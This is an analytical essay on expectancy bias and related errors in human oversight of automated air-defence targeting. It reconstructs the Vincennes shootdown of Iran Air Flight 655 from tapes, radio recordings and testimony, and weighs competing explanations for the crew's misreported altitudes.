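# Expectancy bias when people oversee fast automated targeting decisions

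## How a warship identifies an aircraft and who decides to fire

Expectancy bias is the tendency to read, recall or report evidence as closer to what one expected than it is. It matters in air defence because the person who decides whether to fire on an aircraft usually cannot see it. They see a symbol on a screen, which a computer or a colleague has identified, and may have minutes or only seconds to accept or reject that identification. By then they already believe something about the symbol, perhaps because an intelligence warning came in that morning or because the last few contacts from the same airfield were fighters.

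A crew can mistake a hostile aircraft for a harmless one, or a harmless one for a threat. In 1987 the captain of the frigate USS Stark judged an incoming Iraqi aircraft harmless, and its attack killed members of his crew. The next year the cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655, an airliner with some 290 people aboard, after its crew mistook it for a fighter. Hutchins, Morrison and Kelly (1996), in *Principles For Aiding Complex Military Decision Making*, give these two events as the reason the US Navy began a research programme on tactical decisions under stress. That programme is one reason so much of the evidence on this subject is naval and American.

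### From a radar return to an identity

Suppose a cruiser is patrolling a narrow gulf when its radar detects an object 45 nautical miles away, climbing out of an airfield that airliners and fighters share. The ship's combat system opens a track, which records the object's position, course, speed and altitude, along with the number and identity assigned to it. The object is approaching the ship at 360 knots, or six nautical miles a minute. If the captain wants to decide whether to fire before it is within ten nautical miles, the crew has a little under six minutes to identify it.

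Radar alone cannot establish what an aircraft is. The Vincennes had the Aegis combat system, which joins a powerful radar to computers that control the ship's weapons. Admiral William Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, reviewed the case in the US Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight 655* (1988) and pointed out that nobody had ever advertised Aegis as able to identify a type of aircraft. The ship's radar operators could not even tell a large aircraft from a small one. The crew therefore has to infer identity from clues. Hutchins and colleagues count about twelve that a crew with complete data would use, and they warn that two or three alone give no definite answer, because the values typical of threats overlap with those typical of everything else.

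Ships share tracks over a data link, and a track's number can change, so an operator who has memorised the old number may ask about the wrong aircraft. In 1988 the Vincennes's track acquired a new number within minutes of detection. When an operator later selected the old number, the console showed a different aircraft 110 miles away.

Course is a weak clue near an airway, because an airliner whose route passes over the ship approaches as an attacker would, on a constant bearing with its range shrinking. Speed is hardly better. Our track's speed of 360 knots fits both a climbing Airbus and an Iranian F-14 fighter on patrol. According to the US Department of Defense inquiry, an Airbus normally climbs at 350 to 370 knots and cruises at 450 to 460, while Iranian F-14s patrolled at 350 to 400 and reached 500 to 550 when intercepting other aircraft.

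Altitude is a more useful cue. Hutchins and colleagues report that crews generally do not regard an aircraft above 20,000 feet as a threat and become more suspicious below 10,000. Between those heights, altitude has little effect on their judgment. An airliner that has just taken off must climb through both of these lower ranges. The trend in its altitude would help crews identify it, because a steady climb is a poor way to begin an attack on a ship, but someone has to take at least two readings and compare them to see the trend.

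The crew can also query the aircraft by radio using identification friend or foe (IFF), which the aircraft's transponder answers with a code. Modes I, II and IV are military, while civil and military aircraft both use Mode III. The 1988 inquiry called Mode III the least reliable for that reason. Iranian military aircraft had at times answered in Mode III as well as the military modes, and airliners had changed their codes while crossing the Gulf. A civil code is therefore weak evidence that an aircraft is civilian. A military code seems to be much stronger evidence, provided that it came from the aircraft being queried, which can be hard to confirm. On the Vincennes's equipment, the operator set a "range gate", the band of distance from which the set would accept replies, and the gate did not move with the selected track. Certain weather also creates a duct, a layer of air near the surface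 that traps radio waves and carries them well past their usual range. If the gate was still set on the airfield and there was a duct over the water, an operator querying an airliner already out at sea could receive a reply from a military aircraft parked on the ground.

A warship also carries passive receivers that pick up other radars and match them to known types. A fighter's radar would be good evidence of a fighter, though some threatening and harmless aircraft carry the same type. Picking up no signal is much harder to interpret, because F-14s could fly with their radars off, and none of the three American warships in the 1988 incident picked up the airliner's weather radar.

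Next the ship calls the aircraft by radio, on the military and civil distress frequencies. A hostile pilot might ignore the call, but an airline pilot might also fail to answer because he is busy with the climb and two air traffic controllers, is not listening to that frequency, or does not realise that the "unidentified aircraft" is his own. The inquiry judged that the standard warnings were ambiguous about which aircraft was being called. Following the ship's directions can also be dangerous. In June 1988 a British Airways flight acknowledged a challenge from the frigate USS Halyburton, turned as directed, and immediately had a near miss with another airliner.

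The remaining evidence is the aircraft's schedule and route. Airliners often leave late, and ships in the Gulf had poor information about them. One control centre handled at least 1,775 commercial flights in a week, and the fleet first received airline schedules five days before the shootdown. Eighteen commercial air corridors crossed the Gulf and covered at least half of its navigable waters, so a hostile aircraft could easily be inside one. Iraqi and Iranian military aircraft had in fact followed them. An airliner could also look suspicious inside its own corridor. The corridor in question was 20 miles wide, but a crew that had only seen airliners keep to the centreline might suspect one that was three miles off it.

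Liebhaber and Feher's *Air Threat Assessment* (2002) summarised studies of US Navy personnel who had worked in air defence at sea for an average of three and a half years. The researchers listed 18 cues for assessing aircraft, but participants typically used only 6 to 13 of them. The six with the most weight were, in order, the track's origin, its IFF mode, intelligence reports, altitude, closeness to an air lane, and radar emissions. Participants first formed a hypothesis, such as "commercial airliner", which then determined which cues they looked at and what values they expected. A conflicting value in one of the six main cues could change how threatening they rated the aircraft, but the researchers found no evidence that conflicting data made anyone switch to a different hypothesis. Participants fitted the conflicting value into their existing hypothesis, and in about 36% of such cases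 they offered an explanation for it.

The researchers inferred these hypotheses, which they call templates, from which cues people used. They did not study how a template forms or what activates it. If their account is roughly right, expectation affects identification from the start, in skilled people as well as novices, and usually for the good reason that nobody has time to examine eighteen cues on every aircraft.

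### Who tells the captain what

The combat information centre is the room in a warship where operators watch sensor data, identify tracks and control weapons. It typically has more than twenty consoles. When Hutchins and Duffy (1992), in *Decision Making Evaluation Facility for Tactical Teams*, described a simulator for experiments on such crews, they reduced the room to six positions on an Aegis cruiser. With duties filled in from the record of the Vincennes, the air side works roughly like this:

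- The electronic warfare supervisor reports which radars the ship's receivers have picked up, and from what bearing.
- The identification supervisor sends the IFF queries, checks the airline schedule and announces what the track appears to be.
- The tactical information coordinator follows the track and calls out its range and altitude.
- The anti-air warfare coordinator directs these people, orders the radio challenges and asks permission for the steps that lead to firing.
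- The tactical action officer helps the captain to fight the ship as a whole, which includes whatever is happening on the surface.
- The commanding officer decides whether to engage.

Captains adapt this arrangement to suit the mission. On the Vincennes, another officer sat beside the captain as his main adviser on air warfare and also had to report the air and surface picture to headquarters by radio.

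These people communicate mostly by speaking over internal voice circuits through headsets, often on more than one circuit at a time. The US Department of Defense inquiry found that the main command circuit on the Vincennes was meant for a handful of coordinators, but so many other stations had joined it that it was difficult to get information across.

The captain of an Aegis cruiser of that period could look at four large screens, each 42 inches square, that showed tracks as symbols on a map with lines for course and speed. An operator could attach a label of up to 24 characters to any symbol, so if someone typed "F-14", everyone in front of the screen could read it. The screens did not show altitude in real time, though it might contradict the label. To get it, a person had to select the track at a console and read a small panel of text. The captain of the Vincennes did not usually read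 his own panel. He relied on operators who, he said, were better trained to do so.

Crowe wrote that in battle it is impossible to double-check every piece of data, and that senior officers must depend on their subordinates. He was surely right, but a captain therefore receives mostly conclusions. He hears "descending" without the two altitudes that would justify it. When three people say it, he has no quick way to learn whether each of them read a panel or one did and the other two repeated what they heard.

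### What the machine does, and when it fires

Much of this work has long been automated. The US Navy's *AEGIS Weapon System* (2021) describes the system as automated from detection to kill and able to handle more than 100 tracks at once. Aegis turns radar returns into tracks and correlates other data with them. When the correlation works, an IFF reply or a report from another ship is attached to the right track. A Navy specification for combat-system manuals, *MIL-DTL-24784/3B (SH)*, lists the remaining steps as identification, threat evaluation, pairing of threats with weapons, engagement, and assessment of the result.

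*Mapping the Development of Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2017), from the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), found similar automatic air defence systems in at least 89 countries. Their method of recognising a threat is often very simple, and according to the report they generally use trajectory and velocity. The computer of the Phalanx, a rapid-firing gun that defends ships at close range, first checks whether the target is moving closer or farther away. The British Rapier missile system needs six seconds from detection to launch.

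Here, a recommendation is the identity a machine proposes for a track or the action it proposes against that track, and the reviewer is the person who may approve, reject or stop the engagement. In approval mode the system fires only if a person agrees, while in veto mode it fires unless a person stops it. In *Principles for the Combat Employment of Weapon Systems with Autonomous Functionalities*, Work (2021) uses the common terms "in the loop" and "on the loop" for much the same distinction. He explains that Aegis and the US Army's Patriot missile system have automatic modes for raids too large for human operators to handle, and that both can revert quickly to human control. ARI's *Hands on the Trigger* (2026) lists Phalanx, Aegis and Patriot among systems that can choose and engage targets under defined conditions without a person triggering each shot.

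If a distracted reviewer does nothing, the system holds fire in approval mode, which may lose the ship, and fires in veto mode, which may kill a planeload of passengers. People sometimes use a veto arrangement without any automation. The captain of the Vincennes ran his air defence by "command by negation", in which subordinates proceed unless the captain objects.

Crews also make part of the decision in advance. On US warships they enter settings that the Navy calls doctrine, which select and adjust the system's automated reactions, according to the same specification. In *A Human-Centric Framework*, Deveraux (2026) argues that human involvement counts most at this earlier stage, when people set the limits and choose to switch the system on. He doubts that being able to override the system later means much at the speed of a missile attack. His argument relies on reasoning about speed and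 trust rather than measured reaction times, and it is more convincing for a missile seconds away than for an aircraft that takes six minutes to arrive. Meaningful human control is the proposed standard that people must have enough understanding, time and power over a use of force to be responsible for it.

Recommendations from AI systems are harder for a reviewer to check. When a system classifies a track by a few written rules, an officer can learn the rules and see which one the track has met. The attraction of a model trained on examples is that it can weigh many more clues together, including patterns that nobody wrote down, but the reviewer can no longer work through its reasoning mentally. US policy therefore requires such systems to be explainable to the people who work with them, which, according to Deveraux, helps operators judge a machine's accuracy and risk. ARI wants systems certified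 before the military signs a contract, so that buyers know under what conditions a system is most likely to fail.

Work is more hopeful and expects AI to reduce misidentification, though he warns that current AI is brittle in unexpected circumstances. He suggests that better fusion of data might have prevented the loss of Flight 655. However, the inquiry found that the ship's sensors had recorded the aircraft accurately, so better data would have helped only if it had changed what people read and said.

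### Four errors that look alike

The 360-knot track described earlier might be an airliner. An operator who has heard that a fighter is coming could glance at a panel that shows 11,000 feet and climbing, yet report that the aircraft is descending. This would be expectancy bias, since the operator had the correct reading in view but misreported it because they expected a fighter.

Confirmation bias is seeking or favouring evidence for a belief already held. Here the operator reads and reports every panel correctly, but spends the remaining minutes searching for a military IFF code and never opens the airline timetable.

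Automation bias is following a machine's output, or failing to act without its prompt, when other available evidence contradicts it. For example, a reviewer approves an engagement because the console labels the track hostile, even though the altitude and civil code on the same console suggest otherwise. Deveraux describes the bias more loosely, as accepting what the machine provides on the assumption that it is correct. The condition about contrary evidence is worth keeping, because trusting a reliable machine when nothing contradicts it is not obviously a mistake.

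Anchoring is adjusting too little from a starting value. For example, one officer first rates the threat at six out of seven, then lowers the rating to five after learning that the aircraft is transmitting a civil code and climbing steadily. A colleague who sees the same evidence without first rating the threat gives it a two.

One engagement can contain all four, and a machine's label can create the expectation that distorts an operator's next reading. Researchers do not always distinguish the terms. Hutchins and Duffy suggest that confirmation bias may have occurred on the Vincennes, and they support this by quoting the inquiry's opinion that operators unconsciously distorted data to fit a preconceived scenario. Distorting data is closer to expectancy bias as defined here. The distinction matters because a prompt to check the timetable may help an operator whose search is one-sided, but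 it does not help one who has just misread the altitude.

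## Comparing the crew's reports with the recorded data: Iran Air Flight 655

By the morning of 3 July 1988, the crew of the Vincennes had several good reasons to expect an air attack. The oldest was the attack on the frigate USS Stark on 17 May 1987, which an Iraqi aircraft carried out by mistake during a campaign against Iranian shipping. Stark's captain had thought the aircraft was harmless, the opposite of the error the Vincennes crew would make. American commanders in the Gulf then received revised rules of engagement and, according to the US Department of Defense inquiry, a reminder that they did not have to be shot at before responding.

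Airliners shared the airfield at Bandar Abbas with the Iranian air force, whose fighters had also threatened American ships. On 18 April 1988, when American and Iranian forces fought in the same waters, F-4s took off from there. One kept closing on USS Wainwright despite repeated warnings until the ship fired and damaged it. Shortly before the shootdown, Iran moved F-14s to the airfield, three of them according to the naval historian Cox (2018) in *The Fog of War*. He adds that the United States had no intelligence that Iran had armed them with anti-ship missiles, though analysts thought it possible. Headquarters described the F-14s to the Vincennes as an increased threat to allied aircraft, but the ship also had intelligence that a modified F-14 could bomb it from within two miles. On 2 July another cruiser warned one off. There were also warnings of an unusual assault over the Fourth of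 July weekend and of Iranian retaliation for a recent Iraqi victory.

In the month up to 2 July, American ships issued 150 radio challenges to aircraft, 125 to Iranian military aircraft and two to airliners. These figures count only aircraft that had already made some crew suspicious, but an officer who knew them might well assume that the next aircraft he challenged would be military. Bandar Abbas alone had ten airline departures scheduled for 3 July, so the odds for an unknown aircraft leaving that airfield were quite different.

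The Vincennes was also fighting Iranian gunboats. At 06:15 (all times are GMT) its helicopter reported fire from the boats, and at 06:43 the ship opened fire on them. The Airbus took off four minutes later. At 06:50 a round jammed in one of the ship's two main guns, and the ship turned hard at 30 knots to keep the other gun pointed at the boats. Books and loose equipment fell off the desks in the combat information center.

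Accounts differ on who caused that fight. Admiral Crowe held Iran responsible. A less heavily censored copy of the US Department of Defense report states that the Vincennes entered Iranian territorial waters during the engagement, which the 1988 public version left out. A 1993 article for the U.S. Naval Institute argues that the ship's captain, Will Rogers, created much of his own time pressure by chasing the boats at top speed. It cites Crowe's later testimony that the boats turned toward the cruiser at 06:42, a minute after Rogers received permission to fire. The gunfight put the crew under pressure whoever started it, but a timeline that begins when the airliner takes off leaves out the decisions that led to the fight.

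It is hard to establish how much each of these things influenced the crew. Rogers gave the inquiry a list of the indicators behind his decision, which included the F-14s, the events of April and the holiday warnings, but not Stark. The investigators added Stark in their own account of his reasons.

### Tapes, radio recordings and memories

Three kinds of evidence survive from the Vincennes, and a reconstruction has to keep them apart.

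The Aegis computers recorded the radar's measurements, the IFF replies that the system matched to each track, and the buttons that most console operators pressed. A courier took the tapes to a Navy laboratory at Dahlgren, Virginia, where the head of the Aegis program office called the data as good as any his analysts had worked with. Reuben Pitts led the team that analyzed them, according to Johns Hopkins APL (2009). Analysts could not extract console actions for the captain, his air-warfare adviser or the tactical action officer, so the tapes do not show what those three men looked at.

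A separate recorder captured what people said over the ship's radio circuits, including their warnings to the aircraft and reports to headquarters.

The rest of the evidence is testimony, from interviews that began on 6 July and formal hearings that ran from 13 to 19 July. The inquiry's list of recorded circuits does not include the internal ones that operators used to speak to each other and to the captain, so every account of someone in the room calling out "descending" relies on memory.

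In the table, the figures for range, altitude and speed come from the ship's system, and the times of remembered events are often the inquiry's estimates.

| Time | Range (nautical miles) | Recorded altitude (feet) | Recorded speed (knots) | Said on recorded radio | Recalled afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 06:47 | 47 | 900 | not listed | | One man heard "possible F-4"; two heard "F-14" |
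| 06:48 | 44 | 2,500 | 232 | | Tactical information coordinator saw a Mode III reply |
| 06:50 | 34 | 6,160 | 334 | Air adviser tells headquarters of an inbound F-14 | Identification supervisor saw a military code, with the aircraft at 9,000 feet |
| 06:51 | 29 | 7,000 | about 350 | Warnings to an "Iranian fighter" and an "unidentified aircraft", both at 7,000 feet | One officer saw it rising slowly; another recalled 8,000 feet and descending |
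| 06:52 | 20 | about 10,000 | 360 | Warning to an "unknown aircraft" at 10,000 feet | Several people recalled a falling altitude |
| 06:53 | 16 | 11,230 | 371 | USS Sides warns the aircraft, giving its civil code | At 15 miles: 11,000 feet (one operator), 7,700 feet (another) |
| 06:54:00 | 12 | 12,370 | 380 | | 7,800 feet, descending, 445 knots |
| 06:54:22, launch | 10 | 12,950 | 385 | | Estimates from 6,000 to 10,000 feet |
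| 06:54, impact | 8 | 13,500 | 383 | | 7,000 feet at 6 miles |

The aircraft climbed throughout. The ship's radar and the airliner's transponder agree on this, so a radar fault is not a plausible explanation for the crew's mistaken altitude reports. Their speed reports were closer to the data. Witnesses who said the aircraft was accelerating were right, although the identification supervisor's figure of 445 knots was about 60 knots too high.

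One operator testified that the aircraft peaked at 12,000 feet when it was 25 miles away and then descended between 25 and 20 miles. The system recorded it at 8,400 feet at 25 miles. He also remembered the aircraft at 7,800 feet when it was ten miles away, and told the inquiry, "That, I haven't been able to get out of my mind." He described the warnings on the military distress frequency as his own, and in the radio recordings the altitudes in those warnings are 4,000, then 7,000, then 9,000 feet. If the voice is his, he was reading out a climb during the period in which he later remembered a descent, so at least part of his error was one of memory.

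Several other people recalled a figure at or near 7,800 feet. The tape records the aircraft passing through that altitude about half a minute after the missiles hit it, as the wreckage fell. The ship's written report at 16:30 that day also gave the figure, along with "descending" and 445 knots. The witnesses had shared an official account for days by the time investigators arrived, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks. Crowe made a similar point about the reports of descent, which came mainly from the tactical information coordinator. Three others supported the coordinator, but it was unclear whether they had concluded independently that the aircraft was descending.

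No recorded warning from the Vincennes in the last minute and a half includes an altitude. The recordings therefore show that operators were reading altitude correctly until the aircraft was about 20 miles away, but not what anyone told the captain after that.

### A military reply from the wrong place

The crew's strongest evidence for a fighter was a military IFF reply, in Mode II with the code 1100. The inquiry's explanation of how an airliner seemed to send it goes like this:

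1. The identification supervisor selected the new track as it left Bandar Abbas and queried it, with his range gate on the airfield, about 47 miles away.
2. He left the track selected for almost 90 seconds, and the gate stayed where it was. The airliner would have flown perhaps six miles in that time.
3. The duct over the water that day reached up to about 485 feet, and could carry the query to military aircraft on the ground and a reply back.
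4. A parked aircraft answered in Mode II. The supervisor saw the code while he had the airliner's track selected, and took it for the airliner's reply.
5. The ship had intelligence that Iranian F-14s used code 1100, so he announced an F-14.

The 90-second figure comes from the tapes, and specialists worked out the height of the duct from the ship's weather data. The parked aircraft is an inference, and investigators thought it could have been an F-14, an F-4 or a C-130 transport. General George Crist, who reviewed the report as head of US Central Command, wrote that nobody could verify the source.

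The evidence for the reply is also testimony, because the set that displayed it was separate from the system that the tapes recorded. Several operators said they had seen a military code, but they disagreed about when. The supervisor said he saw it when the aircraft was at about 9,000 feet. Another man said he saw it when the aircraft was 20 miles away, well after the ship reported an F-14 in the radio recordings.

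The Mode II code almost certainly did not come from the airliner. Throughout the flight, Aegis matched only the civil code 6760 to this track. The manufacturer had never delivered an Airbus with Mode II equipment. The tactical information coordinator testified that he queried the aircraft again after the announcement and received only a Mode III reply. By Crist's account, the supervisor's announcement had convinced the coordinator and the captain's air adviser that they were tracking an F-14, and the reply did not change their minds.

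### How the F-14 label spread

The crew may have been thinking of a fighter before the military reply. Three men thought that an alert about Iranian aircraft had come from the ship's signals-intelligence room as the track appeared. In the less censored copy of the report, the US Department of Defense investigators judge that it probably had. The operator there denied reporting an F-14. The investigators added that the alert carried authority because the crew believed it had come from that room, whether or not it had.

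An operator first gave the track the identity "unknown, assumed enemy", under standing orders, as it crossed the coast. The identification supervisor checked the airline timetable, which was reasonable and might have settled the matter, but the check failed partly because Flight 655 was due to leave at 06:20 and left at 06:47. Cox also blames the dim light and the time zone difference between Bandar Abbas and Dubai.

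At about 06:50 the supervisor announced the military code and a possible F-14 over the main command circuit. The crew quickly repeated the F-14 label. The tactical information coordinator passed it to other ships in code, and an assistant typed "F-14" beside the symbol on one of the large screens. The captain's air adviser told headquarters in Bahrain that an Iranian F-14 was inbound, and a minute later that the ship intended to engage it at 20 miles unless it turned away. Headquarters had no usable data link, so it could not check the identification. The admiral there agreed on condition that the ship warn the aircraft first. One reason he gave was that the Vincennes had identified it as an F-14.

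By 06:51, a man on the Vincennes could hear the label from colleagues, read it on the screen, and know that headquarters had accepted it. None of this was new evidence, because it all came from one or two IFF replies and an alert that its supposed source denied giving. The warnings recorded in that minute show that not everyone had adopted the label. The operator on the military frequency addressed an "Iranian fighter", while his colleague on the civil frequency gave the same altitude but still addressed an "unidentified aircraft".

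An Iranian P-3 patrol aircraft about 60 miles to the west seemed to fit with an attack, since it could guide an attacker to the ship. When the Vincennes challenged the P-3 by radio, its crew answered that they were on a search mission and would stay away. The air adviser still took the P-3's turn toward the ship as a sign of attack.

Lieutenant William Montford, named in the U.S. Naval Institute article, was standing behind the captain, Rogers, when he saw the aircraft climbing slowly through 8,000 or 9,000 feet. He jumped up and said "possible COMAIR", meaning a commercial aircraft, and Rogers raised a hand to acknowledge him. This was about three minutes before launch, so Rogers heard the right answer in time to look into it. But the words that the inquiry attributes to Montford do not mention the climb that prompted them. By that account, Rogers heard a second conclusion without the evidence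 for it, while a code and a label on the screen supported the first.

### The captain's three minutes and forty seconds

According to the inquiry, Rogers decided to fire about 3 minutes and 40 seconds after he first became aware of the track as a possible threat. He turned the firing key at 06:54:05, so he became aware of it at roughly 06:50:25, just as the crew were repeating the F-14 label to each other. Crist wrote that the first thing the air adviser told Rogers was that an F-14 was closing and not answering challenges. Rogers probably never considered the track without that label. He also spent much of the time dealing with the gunboats, which he regarded as the more immediate danger.

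The captain treated the reports with some caution. When the aircraft reached 20 miles, he held fire because the ship had detected no radar signals from it, and he ordered the crew to illuminate it with a missile-guidance radar. A fighter's crew would normally notice such a beam, but an airliner has no equipment to detect it.

The missile operator pressed the button more than twenty times to request radar illumination of the aircraft, but the anti-air warfare coordinator, who had not finished qualifying for his post, did not complete the authorization. The system assigned an illuminating radar only after the captain had turned the firing key. The air adviser recalled that the aircraft had seemed to veer toward USS Montgomery, the frigate alongside, after the order to illuminate. But the recorded course stayed at 210 or 211 degrees from 20 miles until launch, and the ship had not yet sent the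 radar beam that he remembered the aircraft responding to.

According to the inquiry, Captain Rogers received correct ranges and altitudes until the aircraft was about 15 miles away, and the first report of descent came 20 to 30 seconds before his decision. The system logged when he turned the key, so the time of the decision is firm, but the time of the first report is much less certain. The tactical information coordinator testified that he reported a declining altitude at 11 miles, possibly at 10, and at 9. The tape places the aircraft at 12 miles at 06:54:00 and at 10 miles at 06:54:22, so it passed 11 miles a few seconds after Rogers turned the key. If the coordinator remembered the ranges correctly, his reports came too late to affect the decision. But Rogers listed the falling altitude among his reasons, and other witnesses placed the descent earlier, so it seems more likely that the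 coordinator had the ranges wrong.

The two senior reviewers disagreed about how much those reports mattered. Crowe doubted that a single piece of information would have settled the question with so little time left. Crist thought the adviser's last report of a rapid descent may have been pivotal, and he faulted the adviser for passing it on without looking at the altitude on the console in front of him. The adviser testified that he had reacted to people he knew to be reliable and "had no reason to doubt them".

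Nine of the sixteen indicators on Rogers's list describe the aircraft itself. The ship's data contradict three of these: the falling altitude, the military code, and the maneuvering into an attack position. The other six were roughly accurate. The aircraft was accelerating, on a constant bearing, a few miles off the centerline of its airway, lower than airliners usually flew there, silent on the radio, and giving off no radar signals that the ship could detect. All six also fit an airliner that has just taken off and whose pilot is busy. The three false indicators were the ones that distinguished a fighter from an airliner, which may be why the inquiry thought that a captain using the system's data alone might not have fired.

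### The same track on USS Sides

The frigate USS Sides was about 18 miles north-east of the Vincennes and shared tracks with it over a data link. The Sides crew heard the Vincennes crew report an F-14. The captain of the Sides, Commander David Carlson, judged the aircraft to be no threat.

The captain of Sides gave the inquiry four reasons for not considering the aircraft a threat to his ship: its path would not bring it close, F-14s had little ability to attack ships, his crew had detected no radar signals from it, and there was no precedent for such an attack. He noted an altitude of 11,000 feet and turned his attention to the patrol aircraft. In a 1992 interview for the U.S. Naval Institute article, he gave slightly different reasons, starting with the aircraft's climb and low speed, and no longer mentioned its path relative to his ship. His 1988 account probably deserves more weight because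 he gave it within weeks of the event, before the public argument over the case.

Carlson had accepted the label and decided that an F-14 behaving like this was not attacking. Neither of his own accounts supports Cox's claim that he took the aircraft for a civilian airliner. Some of his operators did recognize an airliner. One challenged the aircraft, read its civil code and an altitude of 7,000 feet, and concluded that it was a "haj" flight, the crews' name for this regular service. A second man agreed and said that the two had told the tactical action officer, but that officer did not recall hearing it.

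No data tapes were available from Sides, so most of this account is testimony. The exception is the ship's last warning on the civil distress frequency, which identified the aircraft by its civil code, 6760. According to the U.S. Naval Institute article, Sides sent it about 40 seconds before the Vincennes fired, and it was the only warning the pilot could not have mistaken for a call to someone else. The Vincennes was monitoring the frequency when Sides read out the correct code, and its own operator was preparing to speak when he heard another ship's challenge.

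The crews of the Vincennes and the Sides both had the label "F-14", and some of the people who heard it still read the track correctly, so the label did not make the mistake inevitable. Witnesses from the Sides misremembered numbers too. One recalled 480 knots when the recorded speed was 232, another recalled 10,000 feet just as the aircraft was leaving the airfield, and two got digits of the civil code wrong. An inflated speed or a garbled code is therefore weak evidence that someone expected an attack. A mistaken memory of a descent is stronger evidence, because several people on the Vincennes recalled one and none of the Sides witnesses in the inquiry's timeline did.

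The comparison is not a controlled test, however, because the ships differed in far more than what their crews expected. The aircraft was heading almost straight for the Vincennes and would have passed Sides at a distance. The Vincennes was firing its guns and swerving, and its crew had the military reply, which nobody on Sides reported seeing. Rogers had to choose whether to fire, whereas Carlson could be wrong about the other ship's target with less risk to his own ship. A calm crew watching an aircraft that would pass at a distance might have identified it correctly whatever they expected.

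Carlson is also a party to the dispute. In 1989 he publicly criticized the Vincennes for its aggressiveness and revealed its nickname, "Robo Cruiser", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Vincennes Too Aggressive in Downing Jet, Officer Writes*. That is a reason for caution about his later recollections, though some of them reflect badly on him. He told the U.S. Naval Institute writer that when he heard Rogers announce his intention to fire, he reviewed the evidence again and still saw no threat. He did not call the Vincennes because he assumed that the crew of an Aegis cruiser with an intelligence team aboard knew something he did not. He did not learn until after the missiles hit that his own operators had identified the plane as an airliner.

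## Deciding whether expectation caused the misreading

The Vincennes crew expected an attack and then reported that a climbing airliner was descending. Their expectation could have caused the false report, but so could a wrong track number, a range that someone mistook for an altitude, or a memory that formed after the missiles hit. These causes need different remedies. A navy that blames expectation will change its training but may keep a system that assigns the same track number to two aircraft in turn.

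### Scenario fulfilment

Rear Admiral William Fogarty, who led the US Department of Defense inquiry, could not reconcile the tapes with the testimony. He asked the Navy for a psychiatrist and a physiologist, who reached Bahrain after the formal hearings had closed. Drawing on their advice, he wrote that stress, task fixation and "unconscious distortion of data may have played a major role". He wrote that the tactical information coordinator, once convinced the track was an F-14, "appears to have distorted data flow" unconsciously to make the evidence "fit a preconceived scenario". Fogarty called this scenario fulfilment.

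Both statements are hedged, and the second is about one man rather than the whole crew. Fogarty added that the coordinator thought the officer in charge of air warfare was weak and inexperienced, that he took the lead himself, and that everyone accepted his reports. General Crist, who reviewed the case, was more definite. He reasoned that the coordinator could not have been reading his panel, because the panel showed the aircraft climbing. But the medical advice he quoted was only that scenario fulfilment "could seem as applying in this case".

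If expectation distorted the coordinator's reading, the errors should have made the aircraft look more dangerous, and they should have begun soon after he became convinced it was an F-14. He believed this from about 06:50, but the altitudes that reached the captain were correct for more than three minutes after that. Expectation alone doesn't explain the delay well. If it played a part, something else must have contributed, perhaps growing alarm as the captain's decision approached. By then the coordinator was taking "every open shot" on the circuit to keep the captain's attention on the aircraft, and towards the end he was reportedly yelling.

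The direction of the errors also fits this explanation poorly. Dotterway's (1992) master's thesis, *Systematic Analysis of Complex Dynamic Systems*, compares eighteen altitudes that crew members recalled with the recorded ones. Of the eight from before the aircraft came within 15 miles, seven were too high, by 500 to 5,800 feet. People expecting an attacker should have remembered it as too low. From 15 miles inward, nine of the ten were too low, by roughly 3,000 to 7,000 feet. People might produce this pattern if they were reconstructing a dive from memory, since an aircraft has to be high before it can dive. Vague memory could also produce some of it, because anyone who remembers "about 9,000 feet" for the whole flight will be too high at the start and too low at the end.

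On 6 October 1988 five psychologists, Baruch Fischhoff, Robert Helmreich, Richard Nisbett, Richard Pew and Paul Slovic, testified to a panel of the House Armed Services Committee on behalf of the American Psychological Association. According to Roberts's *Reconstructing Combat Decisions* (1992), they concluded that predictable failures of judgement under stress, compounded by complex technology, had "clearly contributed" to the shootdown. Fogarty had written only "may have", and the psychologists had no new evidence from the ship. They relied on the inquiry's report and the senior officers' reviews of it. Roberts objects that they turned a speculation into a finding. She is right about the evidence, because the psychologists could testify with authority that people make this kind of error but had no independent way of knowing whether the coordinator had made it. They also asked for more research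 on decisions under stress, and Congress authorised the Navy programme that produced many of the later studies.

### Could five people make the same mistake?

Captain Rogers never accepted scenario fulfilment as the explanation. He asked the Navy's medical team how five people at separate consoles could have seen something that the data did not support. In the passage he quotes from their report, the team agreed that expectation can lead people to misinterpret data. But they thought it "highly implausible" that five or more operators, most of them experienced with the equipment, would all have the same distortion after looking at their displays long enough to take them in.

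Roberts attributes both opinions to one medical team, which is odd, and the dates do not fit a single visit. Fogarty signed his report on 28 July, but the team Rogers describes spent three days with the crew and left on 7 August. There may have been two visits or two teams, or one of the dates may be wrong. The quotation comes from Rogers's 1992 memoir, *Storm Center*, and he had an obvious interest in the answer.

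The objection is good only if the five operators read their displays independently. Suppose, for illustration, that each had a 5% chance of misreading the altitude. If they read it independently, the chance that all five would misread it is about three in ten million. If four of them repeated what the fifth said, the chance that all five would report a wrong altitude is 5%.

Admiral Crowe doubted that the reports were independent, and the timeline in the US Department of Defense report gives his doubt some support. One radar operator said he had heard that the target had dropped 5,000 or 6,000 feet. The man who wrote the ship's report and the captain's air adviser both recalled hearing about a descent. None of the three entries describes anyone reading a lower altitude from a panel.

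The crew shared other mistakes. The U.S. Naval Institute's *Vincennes Case Study* reports that at least four people in the combat information centre testified that the airliner had taken off towards the north-east, when it had taken off towards the south-west. More than one operator also gave its civil code as 6675 instead of 6760. Fogarty attributed the wrong codes to imperfect recall. The IFF set may instead have displayed 6675, in a reply from the same parked aircraft that may have sent the military code. Witnesses who give the same wrong number probably got it from a common source, which could be a colleague or a machine.

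### Two aircraft with the same track number

Rogers had his own explanation, which Dotterway sets out and supports. Each ship on the data link numbers new tracks from its own block. The Vincennes numbered the airliner 4474, and USS Sides reported the same aircraft as 4131. The Vincennes's computer matched the two tracks as one aircraft and adopted 4131, which freed 4474, without alerting any operator. By Rogers's account, the destroyer USS Spruance then gave 4474 to an A-6, an American attack aircraft descending over the Gulf of Oman, and the British ship HMS Manchester passed that track to the Vincennes as the airliner was nearing 20 miles.

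Rogers says he then asked, "What is 4474 doing?" An operator typed in the number instead of selecting the airliner's symbol, and reported an aircraft descending from 12,000 feet at 459 knots. If this is what happened, the operator misread nothing and gave an accurate report about the wrong aircraft.

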